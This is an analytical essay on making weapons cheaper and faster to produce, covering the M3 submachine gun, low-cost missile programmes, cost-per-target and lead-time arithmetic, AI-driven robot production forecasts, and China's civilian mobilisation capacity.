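The M3 submachine gun cost less to make than the Thompson, the army's existing weapon. The Thompson's body was machined from forged steel, and even the simplified M1A1 version needed a lot of machining. Germany and Britain were already making submachine guns largely from stamped sheet steel, and the gun designer George Hyde worked with General Motors' Inland division on the M3 as an American equivalent.

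The M3 submachine gun went from a concept on paper to production in seven months, according to American Rifleman's *World War II Field Fix for the M3 Grease Gun*. That count leaves out some earlier work, since the firearms writer Frank Iannamico dates the army's first requirements for a stamped gun to February 1941. The army approved the M3 in January 1943 and ordered 300,000 from General Motors' Guide Lamp division in Anderson, Indiana. The first guns came off the line in May.

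Guide Lamp normally made headlamps, hubcaps and bumper guards. The M3's body was two stamped halves that workers welded together, and Iannamico notes that making it required a battery of large hydraulic presses. The M3 was therefore easy to make only in a factory like Guide Lamp's. The British Sten, whose body was a piece of steel tube, would have been much easier for a small workshop to make.

The bolt and barrel were the only major parts that needed much machining. Guide Lamp bought the bolts from another company. To make barrels, workers squeezed a steel tube around a grooved rod, which formed the rifling without cutting it. Each 40-inch tube made five barrels. American Rifleman's *The M3 & M3A1 'Grease Guns'* (2005) gives the price as $18.36 for the gun and $2.58 for the bolt. The total of $20.94 was about half the price of an M1A1 Thompson.

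The redesign removed most of the machining but made welding a new bottleneck. Production started badly because welding heat warped the thin steel and the two halves were hard to line up. Guide Lamp had planned to make 20,000 guns by July 1943 but completed only 900, so the army ordered more Thompsons. By June 1944 the factory was making 1,000 M3s a day. The time allowed for welding each body was about 12 minutes, so that output required around 200 hours of welding a day, or at least nine welding stations running non-stop.

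In army tests, the M3 worked better in mud and dust than any earlier submachine gun. Its bolt slid on two steel rods and never touched the inside of the body, so dirt was less likely to jam it. But soldiers soon found that the cocking handle could break, because of poor steel and heat treatment, and that the magazine fell out if they pressed the catch by accident.

An M3 in a Luxembourg museum has a makeshift repair. Somebody removed the crank handle, cut a channel in the body and attached a simpler handle to the bolt. The improved M3A1, which the army adopted in December 1944, had no cocking handle. The soldier pulled the bolt back by putting a finger into a hole in it. Guide Lamp also added a guard around the magazine catch.

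The magazine kept jamming in dirty conditions. Iannamico calls it a mystery that the designers did not use the Thompson's magazine, which was reliable and already in production. That magazine would have been an obvious choice under the first step of the procedure. Despite these faults, Guide Lamp made more than 600,000 M3s by the end of the war.

### Missiles and drones for ordinary factories

Several American programmes now apply the same approach to missiles and long-range drones. In *The Pentagon Must Build Weapons Differently to Mobilize for the Information Age*, Patt and Clark describe three of them, mostly in terms of the programmes' goals.

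The Enterprise Test Vehicle is a cruise missile programme run by the air force and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its designers keep the guidance and sensors separate from the missile's structure, so they can change one without redesigning the other. The navy wants its MACE air-launched missile to cost under $300,000 when made at a rate of 500 or more a year, and to fly about as far as missiles costing ten times as much. It hopes to use existing guidance systems and rocket motors with 3D-printed parts, though the motors would still need propellant.

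Anduril's Barracuda-500 is one of the missiles in the Enterprise Test Vehicle programme. When Anduril announced the Barracuda family in 2024, it claimed that the missiles had half as many parts as competing designs and that workers could assemble one with about ten common tools. If so, many ordinary factories could assemble them. But the claim does not cover the supply of small jet engines and warheads, and faster assembly will not help a factory that is waiting for either.

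The third programme, the Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM), is a low-cost cruise missile for Ukraine that must be able to navigate without GPS. In August 2025 the US State Department approved a possible sale of 3,350 missiles and related equipment for an estimated $825 million. That is about $246,000 a missile, but the total includes guidance units and support, so the missile itself should cost less. The approval allows the sale to go ahead but does not confirm that any missiles were delivered.

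There is better evidence of delivery for the LUCAS attack drone, which the Pentagon has already deployed to the Middle East. Officials say it costs about $35,000 and that they intend to have several manufacturers build it. The deployment is good evidence that its maker could supply working drones quickly, but much weaker evidence that ordinary factories could make thousands a month. It also doesn't show how many would get past a strong air defence.

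### Is the shortage of weapons self-imposed?

Patt and Clark of the Hudson Institute argue that America's weapons shortage is "self-imposed" because the Pentagon orders designs full of custom parts. They write that even a new production line would at best double a missile's output, and it would use up the same limited stock of parts.

The United States has a $100 billion electronics contract-manufacturing industry that makes products as complex as MRI machines. Patt and Clark want the Pentagon to design a new family of weapons that these companies could build. They would also replace one-off qualification with continuous testing, and reward suppliers for delivering on time and in quantity rather than for meeting arbitrary performance targets.

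In the institute's longer report, Clark and colleagues call on the military to accept weapons that are good enough for their first use, and to change how it uses a weapon when the affordable design falls short. For example, if a cheaper missile has half the range, an aircraft might have to launch it from closer to the target. The shorter range makes the missile easier to build but puts the aircraft at more risk.

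The argument is convincing for circuit boards, airframes and software, which commercial firms already know how to make. The historical evidence is weaker. Patt and Clark write that wartime America turned car plants into aircraft and bomb factories by designing or redesigning weapons to be producible. Chrysler's engine and the M3 fit that description, but most explosives and large bombers came from new plants. They also claim that the three missile programmes prove the approach can work, but most of their evidence is price and output targets.

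Critics worry that commercial parts would compromise performance or security. Patt and Clark reply that a weapon soldiers have is far more useful than an empty stockpile. This is true only if the weapon can do the job. A small drone cannot catch a ballistic missile, and a light warhead cannot destroy a deep bunker. Clark and colleagues concede that quadcopters are generally not relevant over the distances of the Indo-Pacific.

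Wanek also favours simpler weapons that factories can make in large numbers, but he wants a balanced mix of these and advanced ones. Patt and Clark say their new family would complement existing missiles, so they differ from him mainly over how much of the budget each kind should get.

### Comparing weapons by target destroyed

A cheap missile is a bargain only if it destroys targets often enough. Let c be the cost of one missile and p the probability that it destroys its target. This probability covers everything that has to go right, from launch to getting past the defences to doing enough damage. If the attacker fires one missile at a time and stops when the target is destroyed, then on average

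missiles per target = 1 / p

cost per target = c / p

An attacker who cannot check the result between shots has to launch several at once. For a probability C of destroying the target, the number needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The table uses MACE's target price and a custom missile that costs ten times as much. The probabilities are invented.

| Missile | Price | Chance of destroying the target | Average number per target | Average cost per target | Number launched together for a 90% chance |
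|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | $3 million | 80% | 1.25 | $3.75 million | 2 |
| Cheap, weak defences | $300,000 | 40% | 2.5 | $750,000 | 5 |
| Cheap, strong defences | $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $3 million | 22 |

If 40 per cent of the cheap missiles destroy their targets, they are clearly the better buy. At 10 per cent they still cost less per target, but a factory making 500 a year would supply enough to destroy only 50 targets, compared with 80 for a line making 100 custom missiles a year.

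If flying each missile into range by aircraft adds $100,000, the cost per target at 10 per cent rises to $4 million for the cheap missile and about $3.9 million for the custom one. The custom missile becomes the less expensive option because the aircraft have to carry eight times as many of the cheap missiles.

The formula for launching several missiles at once holds only if each one succeeds or fails independently. If the enemy can jam the cheap missile's guidance, all 22 may miss. Software updates might restore the missile's accuracy, which is one of the better arguments for the adaptable designs that Patt and Clark want.

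Commanders can estimate p for Ukraine's FPV drones from a long combat record. Estimating p for a new missile before a war is much harder, because it depends on defences the missile has never faced.

### When redesign slows the factory

Even a good design change can reduce output while the factory prepares for it. By Wanek's figures, Ford's 372 early changes to the B-24 took an average of about 130 hours of engineering and 780 hours of retooling each.

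Some changes take far more work than the average. The 1943 change to the nose-turret gun took more engineering time than all 372 early changes together. A new gun can affect the structure around it, the wiring and the ammunition feed, and each of those may need its own fixtures.

Ford's block system limited the disruption. Suppose a plant makes 400 bombers a month and engineers send it 30 changes, each of which stops the line for half a day. The plant would lose 15 days, or about 200 bombers. If managers save up the changes for the next block, toolmakers can prepare new dies and fixtures while the line keeps building the old version. The plant might then stop only once between blocks, for two days, and lose about 27 bombers.

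The drawback is that improvements reach the front later. A change that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, for half a block. At this rate of production, that is about two weeks with blocks of 400 bombers and six weeks with blocks of 1,200. Managers may therefore stop the line to fix a fault that could kill the crew, but hold a more comfortable seat until the next block.

Chrysler also introduced its single water pump with a new batch, starting with the first tank of its third M4A4 order in May 1943, according to Tank Archives. The 5,401 tanks in the first two orders each had five troublesome pumps, which Army mechanics had to deal with. Only 2,098 tanks left the factory with the single pump.

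Engineers can make later changes cheaper by dividing the weapon into parts they can alter separately, as the Enterprise Test Vehicle programme is trying to do. If a new guidance unit fits the old space and power supply, the factory can keep its dies for the missile's body. If the unit is too big, engineers must redesign the body as well, the same problem Chrysler had with the multibank engine.

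## What superhuman design could shorten

Chrysler took ten months to go from the army's request for a tank engine to production. Some of that time went on drawings and calculations, which AI might one day finish in hours, and the rest on casting, machining and running real engines. Several well-known AI forecasts assume that machines will eventually speed up both kinds of work, starting in existing factories. The forecasts are mostly about robots, but they matter for weapons because robots need many of the same parts as drones and missiles, including motors, sensors and circuit boards, and because a country with enough robots could use them to build arms plants.

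### A billion robots from car factories

Todd works from weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and he takes each to weigh 1,500 kilograms:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg of cars a year

He assumes that converted factories could turn out half that weight in humanoid robots, and that each robot weighs 80 kilograms:

135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

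He rounds this up to a billion and thinks the switch might take less than five years. If car factories turn out to be unsuitable, he expects the switch to take much longer. If output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion. He offers these as order-of-magnitude estimates and asks people who know manufacturing to comment.

Weight may be the wrong basis for estimating how many robots a converted car factory could make. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and estimate that a car factory makes about 0.1 cars per square foot each year and a robot factory about 0.09 robots. At those rates, a converted plant would make roughly as many robots as it used to make cars, whereas Todd estimates more than nine robots for every car. Converting every car plant in the world would then yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate.

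The floor-space estimate is unreliable too. It comes from one American factory's production target, which Denain and Rivière cut by 40 per cent. The factory currently makes no more than 500 robots a year. Still, a light robot could easily need as much room as a heavy car, because workers have to fit and adjust dozens of small joints.

Five years also looks short. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in that time would require tenfold growth every year. Denain and Rivière find that American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, and fighter output 2.8-fold. Reaching a billion robots would take nearly eight years at the tank rate and about eleven at the fighter rate. Todd has conceded that wartime industry did not quite sustain tenfold annual growth for five years.

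None of this includes help from AI. Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. In a reply to the essay, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed at even faster growth, with production reaching a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

Kokotajlo imagines giving the AI two decades of company data from firms such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with blueprints of existing robots. Within a week, it might design an improved robot and plan how to refit existing factories to make about a million a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. He also says that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and he expects a superintelligence to be faster than SpaceX by at least the same factor.

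The SpaceX comparison is reasonable evidence that good management can speed up physical work a lot, but much weaker evidence for the whole forecast. Kokotajlo's factories would be making a million robots a year after six months, so the next six months would have to bring another thousandfold increase. His example has design taking one week out of 27, so nearly all the time goes on changing factories, even in one of the fastest forecasts made.

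### Objections and replies

Other readers of Todd's essay objected that robots have far more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, so each kilogram needs more machine time. One suggested doubling the processing required. Todd agreed that this was reasonable. Doubling it would cut his total to about 420 million, but he noted that some robots would weigh less than he had assumed.

Kokotajlo thinks the gap between cars and humanoids is small, since both use batteries, electronics, motors and sensors, and Tesla is developing a robot alongside its cars. A commenter on Todd's site disagreed strongly. He compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making machines, which are built in small numbers to tight tolerances, and expected moving from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Reducers, the precision gears that limit robot output today, support the commenter's argument more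 than Kokotajlo's. However, Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

Maintenance casts more doubt on the robots' estimated running costs than on the production estimate. An average American car covers about 45,000 miles in three years. One reader calculated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time, so it would need 22 times as much maintenance, which might cost more than twice the price of the car. Todd accepted that he might have underestimated hardware costs by a factor of two. One-way drones need no servicing after a flight, but the robots in a drone factory would still need spare motors, which would come out of the same supply as the motors for new robots.

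Making a billion robots a year would probably take less than ten times the world's present lithium production, the amount given in a suggestion Todd passed on. He puts the power use of Tesla's robot at 0.3 kilowatts, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run it for almost seven hours. A billion of these batteries would hold 2 billion kilowatt-hours, which is about the battery capacity the world now makes in a year, according to Denain and Rivière. That would still be an enormous demand, but plants that stopped making electric cars would free a lot of batteries.

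Readers also doubted that every car plant would convert, since people would still want cars. Todd replied that half the plants could still make half a billion robots. His arithmetic is right, but his reply doesn't address what slowed Detroit's conversion in 1941, when companies kept making cars because cars were profitable. Plants might not convert unless robots were extremely profitable or governments ordered cuts in car production.

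Sceptics expect the whole process to take far longer. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* estimates that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. The speaker compares this to Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work but will take years to spread because the company has to expand its fleet and get approval.

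Denain and Rivière estimate that, three years after a sudden rush of demand at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary people are running the factories, so their figures do not refute Kokotajlo's forecast, which is at least a hundred times higher. The difference depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligence could speed up factory work.

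### What the forecasts assume about factories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a more modest scenario than Kokotajlo's reply to Todd. In it, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive most regulations there. AI plans production and directs human construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month, a rate of 12 million a year, which is about an eightieth of the billion that Kokotajlo guessed.

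An appendix explains how this starts. Companies convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories, which then make more advanced robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that with a million superintelligences in charge, conversion goes about five times as fast as in the Second World War, though they say they are very uncertain. Some of the new capacity makes weapons, but most of it goes into building more capacity. A country that followed this plan would therefore have fewer weapons in the first year than if it had used the converted plants to make weapons directly.

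Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, is sceptical of its forecast that a conversion that took three years in wartime could take one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' research. His main historical example is Willow Run, which was building a bomber an hour three years after the government approached Ford. He attributes this to money, government support, talented managers and Ford's ability to build and staff factories. He expects superintelligences to have all four, and notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy Ford.

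Willow Run was a new plant, which makes it an awkward example for a forecast about converting factories. If AI can do the work that Ford's managers and engineers did there, existing buildings and machines matter less than the forecast implies, and construction time matters more.

Forethought expects the first gains to come from people. It roughly estimates that AI instructions would make each worker about twice as productive and each firm about three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these effects would raise physical output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

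That might be roughly right for a machine shop where half the machines stand idle because there aren't enough machinists, but it can't be right for a building full of rocket motors, which have to cure for days whoever gives the instructions. Forethought's figure for firms also comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of that difference reflects better machines rather than better management.

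Forethought expects owners to switch existing factories and machines to making robots later. It thinks this would help robot numbers grow quickly at the start, and that by the time new factories became necessary, better robots would have made them cheaper to build. It estimates that robot numbers would initially double in about a year. For them to double in five months, companies would have to build new factories in weeks rather than one or two years, which Forethought says would be very expensive and probably require new technology.

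Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time with a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. He found that it could double in about a year with 2017 production methods, or in under two years after allowing for construction delays.

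The start would be much slower. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AI can do all human work, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. In the meantime, investors would bid up the price of machinery, and idle factories would come back into use. A government that wanted weapons during those years would compete with robot makers for the same lathes and machinists.

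### Counting the months

For weapons, the effect of fast design depends on what else has to happen before the first ones are ready. A simple formula for the critical path is

T = D + max(F, K, P, E) + V

where all the terms are in months:

- T is the time until the military accepts the first weapons from the line.
- D is design.
- F is putting up or refitting the building.
- K is getting machines and tooling.
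- P is getting parts.
- E is adding capacity for energetics.
- V is testing and approval.

Work on the building, tooling, parts and energetics can go on at the same time, so only the longest of the four adds to the total time. The table applies the formula to a missile, using assumed values for every input.

| Case | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weapon, new plant | 0 + max(24, 12, 12, 30) + 3 | 33 |
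| Existing weapon, converted plant | 0 + max(0, 12, 12, 30) + 3 | 33 |
| Human redesign for existing plant, parts and explosives | 18 + max(0, 6, 3, 3) + 12 | 36 |
| The same redesign by AI | 1 + max(0, 6, 3, 3) + 12 | 19 |
| AI redesign that needs new explosives capacity | 1 + max(0, 6, 3, 30) + 12 | 43 |

Converting a plant removes two years of construction but doesn't deliver the missile any sooner, because production still has to wait 30 months for explosives and propellant. A human redesign avoids that wait, but the design work takes so long that the new weapon arrives three months later than the old one, so a ministry in a hurry would keep the old design. If AI cuts the design work to a month, the redesigned weapon becomes the fastest option by 14 months.

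The gain disappears if the new design still depends on the scarcest input. In the last case, AI has designed a missile that suits the factory and uses ordinary parts but still requires a new explosives plant. The existing weapon needs the same plant, and the new missile arrives ten months later because it needs much more testing. An AI told only to make a missile easier to assemble could easily produce this result.

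Real durations change the answer quite a lot. The next table gives the closest figures from the cases in earlier sections.

| Step | Assumed months | Closest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| New building | 24 | 18 months for Rheinmetall's ammunition factory; two years or more for most Western plants |
| Converted building | 0 | 6–10 months to refit an American car plant |
| Machines and tooling | 12, or 6 after redesign | 6–12 months for machine tools in the Second World War |
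| Parts | 12, or 3 after redesign | 7–10 months for some rocket nozzles; 1–3 months for Chinese drone parts, before shipping |
| Energetics | 30, or 3 after redesign | 18–24 months for a propellant-binder plant |
| Human redesign | 18 | About 5 months until Chrysler had its tank engine running |
| Testing | 3 or 12 | Under 5 months from LUCAS's unveiling to deployment; almost 4 years of flights for the Precision Strike Missile |

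Suppose energetics take 24 months, refitting takes 10 and nozzles take 10. The existing weapon then takes 27 months in either a new or a converted plant. The AI redesign takes 1 + 10 + 12 = 23 months, so it saves four months instead of 14. If human engineers could redesign the weapon in five months, as Chrysler's engineers did with the engine, their version would take 27 months, and AI would save four months over them too.

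If the energetics plant took 18 months, conversion would become worthwhile by itself. The existing weapon would take 27 months in a new plant but 21 in a converted one, two months less than the AI redesign.

These examples still somewhat understate the benefit of redesign. The best reason to redesign a weapon is to avoid refitting the plant, and a press shop that needs only new dies shouldn't take ten months to convert. A missile also takes much more work to design than a tank engine made from car parts, so human engineers would probably need more than five months. A saving of 4 to 14 months seems reasonable given the assumptions and the real cases, provided the weapon can use explosives that are already available.

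In the formula, each stage also starts only after the one before it ends. But a government that already knew which explosive it wanted could order the explosives plant on the first day, and engineers could test hand-built samples during construction. The 43-month case would then take 33 months, with only three months of line approval after the plant opened. Good planning would remove the new missile's ten-month delay, but the missile would still arrive no sooner than the old one.

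### Longer tests and weaker weapons

Once AI has cut design to a month, testing takes most of the remaining time. In the 19-month case, tooling takes six months and testing 12. A simple drone that passed its tests in three months would be ready in ten. With 24 months of tests the total would be 31, and at 26 months the redesigned weapon would lose its advantage over the existing one. If it needed as many months of flights as the Precision Strike Missile, the total would be 54 months.

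Faster design could shorten testing a little, because part of the time is spent working out why something failed and changing the drawings. Suppose the 12 months consist of three rounds, each with three months of physical tests and one month of analysis and redesign. The samples would still need weeks in the heat chamber, but if AI did each round's analysis and redesign in a day or two, testing would take just over nine months and the total would fall to about 16.

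Arriving early is less useful if the redesigned weapon is worse. Let r be its useful output per month as a fraction of the existing weapon's, after allowing for both quantity and effectiveness. A factory that makes five times as many weapons, each a tenth as effective, has an r of 0.5. If production begins at month 19 for the redesigned weapon and at month 33 for the existing one, the existing weapon catches up in total useful output at month

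t = (33 − 19r) / (1 − r)

| Relative useful output per month, r | Month when the existing weapon catches up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 89 |

If r is 1 or more, the existing weapon never catches up with the redesigned one. At an r of 0.5, the redesigned weapon stays ahead for more than two years after its production begins, which could cover a whole war. At 0.1, it leads for 16 months, but its total lead never exceeds 1.4 months of the existing weapon's output. A cheap drone sent against a ballistic missile has an r of zero.

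A country can make the redesigned weapon while it builds the explosives plant for the existing one, as long as the two weapons don't need the same parts. The table then helps more with estimating how long the redesigned weapon will stay useful than with predicting which weapon is better.

### Where to use a fast designer

Governments could use fast design in at least four ways: to invent better weapons, to fit weapons to existing plants, to plan retooling, and to design new factories and machines. These uses shorten different parts of the formula.

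Designing better weapons is the most obvious use of superhuman design, and probably the slowest to produce results. If human engineers would need three years to design a more capable missile, AI might reduce that to one month. But if the missile also needs new explosives capacity and a year of tests, it would still take 43 months. The wait might be worthwhile if each missile destroyed twice as many targets, since destroying the same number of targets would then require half as many motors.

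Software is the exception because a guidance update for existing missiles needs no new buildings, tooling or explosives. One month of design and three of tests would be enough. Raising the chance of a hit from 40 to 60 per cent would destroy 50 per cent more targets with the same number of missiles. Ukrainian developers already update drone software to avoid jamming, and AI that writes code well might bring its first military gains in software.

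Designing weapons to suit existing plants gives the 19-month case, and works best when the weapon can do without the scarce part. In an example from Denain and Rivière, a humanoid robot with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many precision reducers as the simple one in their estimate. At three times as many, the present supply would support about 170,000 robots a year instead of 500,000. Warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and software has often made up for simple hardware. They mention the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose software has achieved precise work with basic grippers.

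A weapon designer could make the same trade by using better guidance software to compensate for a cheaper sensor. Propellant offers fewer such opportunities because software can't replace it.

Planning the retooling faster would help only modestly. Ford's early changes to the B-24 took six hours of retooling for every hour of engineering, so removing all the engineering would have cut the total hours by only 14 per cent. Faster planning would save no time for the existing missile, because tooling is not the longest step. For the AI redesign, cutting tooling from six months to three would shorten the total from 19 months to 16.

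Planning could achieve more by finding spare machines. AI could compare thousands of part drawings with the Pentagon's planned register of American factories and suggest which shop should make each part. The suggestions would be only as good as the register, and owners who do not want the work could leave their machines off it.

Building new factories and machines faster would save the most time, if the optimists are right about construction. If everything in the middle of the formula went five times as fast, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume for conversion, the 30-month wait for explosives would fall to six months. A new plant could then produce the existing weapon in nine months. The AI redesign would take a little over 14 months because it would still need a year of tests.

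Redesigning weapons for old factories is most useful when AI has made design very fast but construction is still slow. Before then, human designers may take too long. Once construction is fast too, it may be quicker to build the right factory for a weapon the military has already approved. Forethought's argument that AI will direct people before it runs robot factories suggests that such a period is likely, but nobody knows whether it would last months or decades.

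### How close AI is to designing weapons

The one-month design time is a guess about future systems, but recent progress makes it less far-fetched than it was a few years ago. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems had begun to prove long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Language models could also control robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Robots trained on recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

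Binder finds today's AI agents clumsy, says his attempts to automate his own job have failed, and does not think current systems are close to matching a skilled employee across all kinds of work. His growth estimates begin when AI systems reach that level.

Mathematics and programming are also easier to check than engineering. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof quickly and at almost no cost, so an AI can try thousands of answers and keep the ones that work. An engineer who wants to know whether a stamped fin will crack after a year in a damp store has to either make some and wait or rely on a prediction. Progress in code is therefore encouraging evidence that AI can improve at engineering work done on a computer, but much weaker evidence that it can improve at the rest.

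Mechanical design happens partly on a computer. Engineers can describe a part to a drawing program in code, so an AI that writes good code can draw a bracket and change its dimensions on request. Choosing a shape that a particular factory can make is harder. Software that minimizes a part's weight has existed for years, but unless engineers restrict it, it tends to suggest branching shapes that suit a 3D printer and that a press shop can't make.

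Simulation lets an AI compare many designs before anyone cuts metal. But a search through thousands of designs can pick ones that score well only because the simulation is wrong. Sheet steel, for instance, springs back slightly when a press opens. If the simulation gets this wrong, the fin with the best score may come out of the die too bent to use. Engineers can correct the simulation with measurements from the real press, but the AI then has to wait for someone to make the parts.

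Manufacturing planning depends even more on local facts, such as how worn a lathe is or which supplier's castings tend to be porous. Workers know many of these facts but have not written them down. At the Mesquite shell factory, an AI might have noticed from the drawings that the production line did not match the current shell, but it would have needed trials to learn how that shell's steel would behave in the machines.

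A convincing test of the proposal would start with a weapon's requirements and a list of the machines and parts that one real factory can get. An AI and a team of engineers would each design a version, the factory would make a few hundred of both, and soldiers would try them. The useful results would be how many months each version took, how many weapons of each version failed, and how often engineers had to correct the AI's work. High scores on drawing or simulation tasks would support a smaller D in the formula, but not a smaller V.

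Such a test would most likely use FPV drones, because they are cheap and Ukraine approves new models quickly. A design that worked in them would be good evidence for other cheap drones. For a missile with a solid motor, the military would still need test firings.

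## Which countries have the most to convert

If AI can redesign weapons to suit existing factories, the countries with the most suitable factories gain the most, and these may not be the countries with the best AI. The table gives rounded figures for 2024 from national accounts and vehicle-industry statistics. Value added is the value of manufacturers' output minus the cost of the parts and materials they buy.

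| | Manufacturing value added | Vehicles made | Change in vehicle output since 2019 | Other useful industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $4.7 trillion | 31 million | +5.6 million | Batteries, motors, circuit boards, small drones |
| United States | $2.9 trillion | 10.6 million | −0.3 million | Aerospace, software |
| European Union | $2.7 trillion | 14 million | About −3 million | Machine tools, chemicals |
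| Japan | $0.8 trillion | 8.2 million | −1.5 million | Machine tools, precision gears, magnets |
| South Korea | $0.5 trillion | 4.1 million | +0.2 million | Battery cells, electronics, artillery |

A fall in output is a rough sign of idle production lines. Europe and Japan have many plants that have lost work, such as Volkswagen's at Osnabrück and Nissan's at Oppama. Nissan plans to stop making cars at Oppama by March 2028. South Korea's plants are busier, so converting them would mean giving up more car sales.

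China has the most idle capacity, even though it makes more vehicles than ever, because its companies have built plants faster than output has grown. The industry ran at about 72 per cent of capacity in 2024, according to official statistics. That implies room for another 12 million vehicles a year, more than the United States makes. Some industry estimates are nearer 50 per cent, which would make China's idle capacity as large as its output.

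American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security* puts China's share of world manufacturing at nearly a third and America's at less than half that. The ratio probably comes from gross output, which counts a part again each time a buyer builds it into something else. By value added, China's manufacturing is only about 1.6 times as large as America's. The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea together exceed China in manufacturing value added and vehicle production.

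China's lead is much bigger in the industries that supply drones. It makes about four-fifths of the world's lithium-ion cells and more than half of its printed circuit boards, while the United States makes about 4 per cent of the boards. The Hoover Institution puts DJI's share of the world market for small commercial drones at 76 per cent. Drone makers also depend on China for carbon fibre and gallium-nitride chips, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. Japan and South Korea are the main alternative sources of magnets and cells, but Korean companies make many of their cells in Europe and the United States.

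### Could China make a billion armed drones a year?

This claim seems to come from a single article, *Factories First* (2025), in which Feldmann and Keselman wrote that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They present this as their own calculation and cite no Chinese plan or target. Feldmann runs a manufacturing business, and the article calls for a very large American drone order. An Anduril employee, writing in American Affairs, later attributed the figure to American analysts and cited the same article.

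The number is conceivable for the electronics. China made about 1.7 billion mobile phones in 2024, each with a circuit board, a battery and at least one camera. The frames would be easy to make. Feldmann and Keselman calculate that a billion one-pound plastic airframes would take less than 1 per cent of even America's plastics output.

Some of their other sums are wrong. They say that assembling a billion drones with ten parts each would use about 1 per cent of the capacity of the American car industry, which assembles 300 billion parts a year. Ten billion parts is over 3 per cent of that. Ten parts per drone also seems low, since an ordinary FPV drone has eight in its motors and propellers alone. The arithmetic error matters little, because 3 per cent is still small.

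The error about batteries is more serious. A billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of cells, or 250 watt-hours each, which Feldmann and Keselman call less than 5 per cent of Chinese output. That would be true only if China made over 5 terawatt-hours a year, but Denain and Rivière put the whole world's output at about 2. The drones would take roughly 16 per cent of China's cells. Idle battery lines could supply some of this, and the rest might have to come from cells meant for electric cars.

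Motors are harder. A billion drones need 4 billion of them. A Ukrainian company tried to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory that was making 1.2 million a year, and it would take more than 3,300 factories of that size to make 4 billion in a year. According to Feldmann and Keselman, one automated machine can produce five million motor components, apparently per year, so each type of machined part would need 800 machines. If a motor contains 10 grams of magnet, the drones would also need 40,000 tonnes of magnets. China makes enough magnets, at a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, but the machining and winding lines would be very difficult to build in under a year.

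The article does not mention explosives. A billion drones carrying one kilogram each would need a million tonnes. The large wartime TNT plant in West Virginia would have made about 45,000 tons in a year at its peak rate, so China would need more than 20 such plants to make that much in a year. Chinese mines and quarries use over 4 million tonnes of explosives a year, and some of these could be used in the drones if the military accepted weaker warheads. But each drone also needs a detonator and a fuze that is safe to handle, and China's civilian explosives industry now makes fewer than a billion detonators a year.

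Fifty million drones a year is a more believable figure for the first year or two. Building them would take 200 million motors, 50,000 tonnes of explosives and under 1 per cent of China's battery cells. That would still be about seven times as many as Ukraine planned to build in 2026.

### China's preparations for using civilian firms

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 covers firms that the state has assigned to switch to making military goods or to make more of them. In peacetime, these firms must write plans, train specialist teams, and store the equipment, materials and technology they would need. Local governments must help them adopt technology and standards that suit both civilian and military products.

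Once China's government orders mobilisation, authorities down to county level can requisition privately owned equipment, buildings and supplies if official reserves run short. Owners must comply and can claim compensation. A mobilisation order normally needs a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act first in an emergency. A revision of the National Defence Law that took effect in 2021 added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilisation.

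These powers go further than America's Defense Production Act, which lets a maker of car doors reject an order for missile fins. The planning duty may be the bigger difference, because a firm that has already stored the right tooling can start months earlier.

In 2016 China created a mobilisation department under the Central Military Commission. From late 2022, provinces and cities opened their own mobilisation offices, whose work includes surveying what local firms could supply. China has also had technical standards since 2015 for making new merchant ships usable by the armed forces, and its military has practised loading vehicles onto civilian ferries.

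The laws don't show how many firms have assigned tasks or how well they have prepared, and China has not mobilised its industry for a major war since the reforms. The pandemic was a small test of converting factories. In early 2020 the car maker BYD built its own face-mask machines and was producing five million masks a day within about five weeks. A mask is much simpler than a weapon, but a company that can build its own production machines doesn't have to wait for them, as American factories did in 1941.

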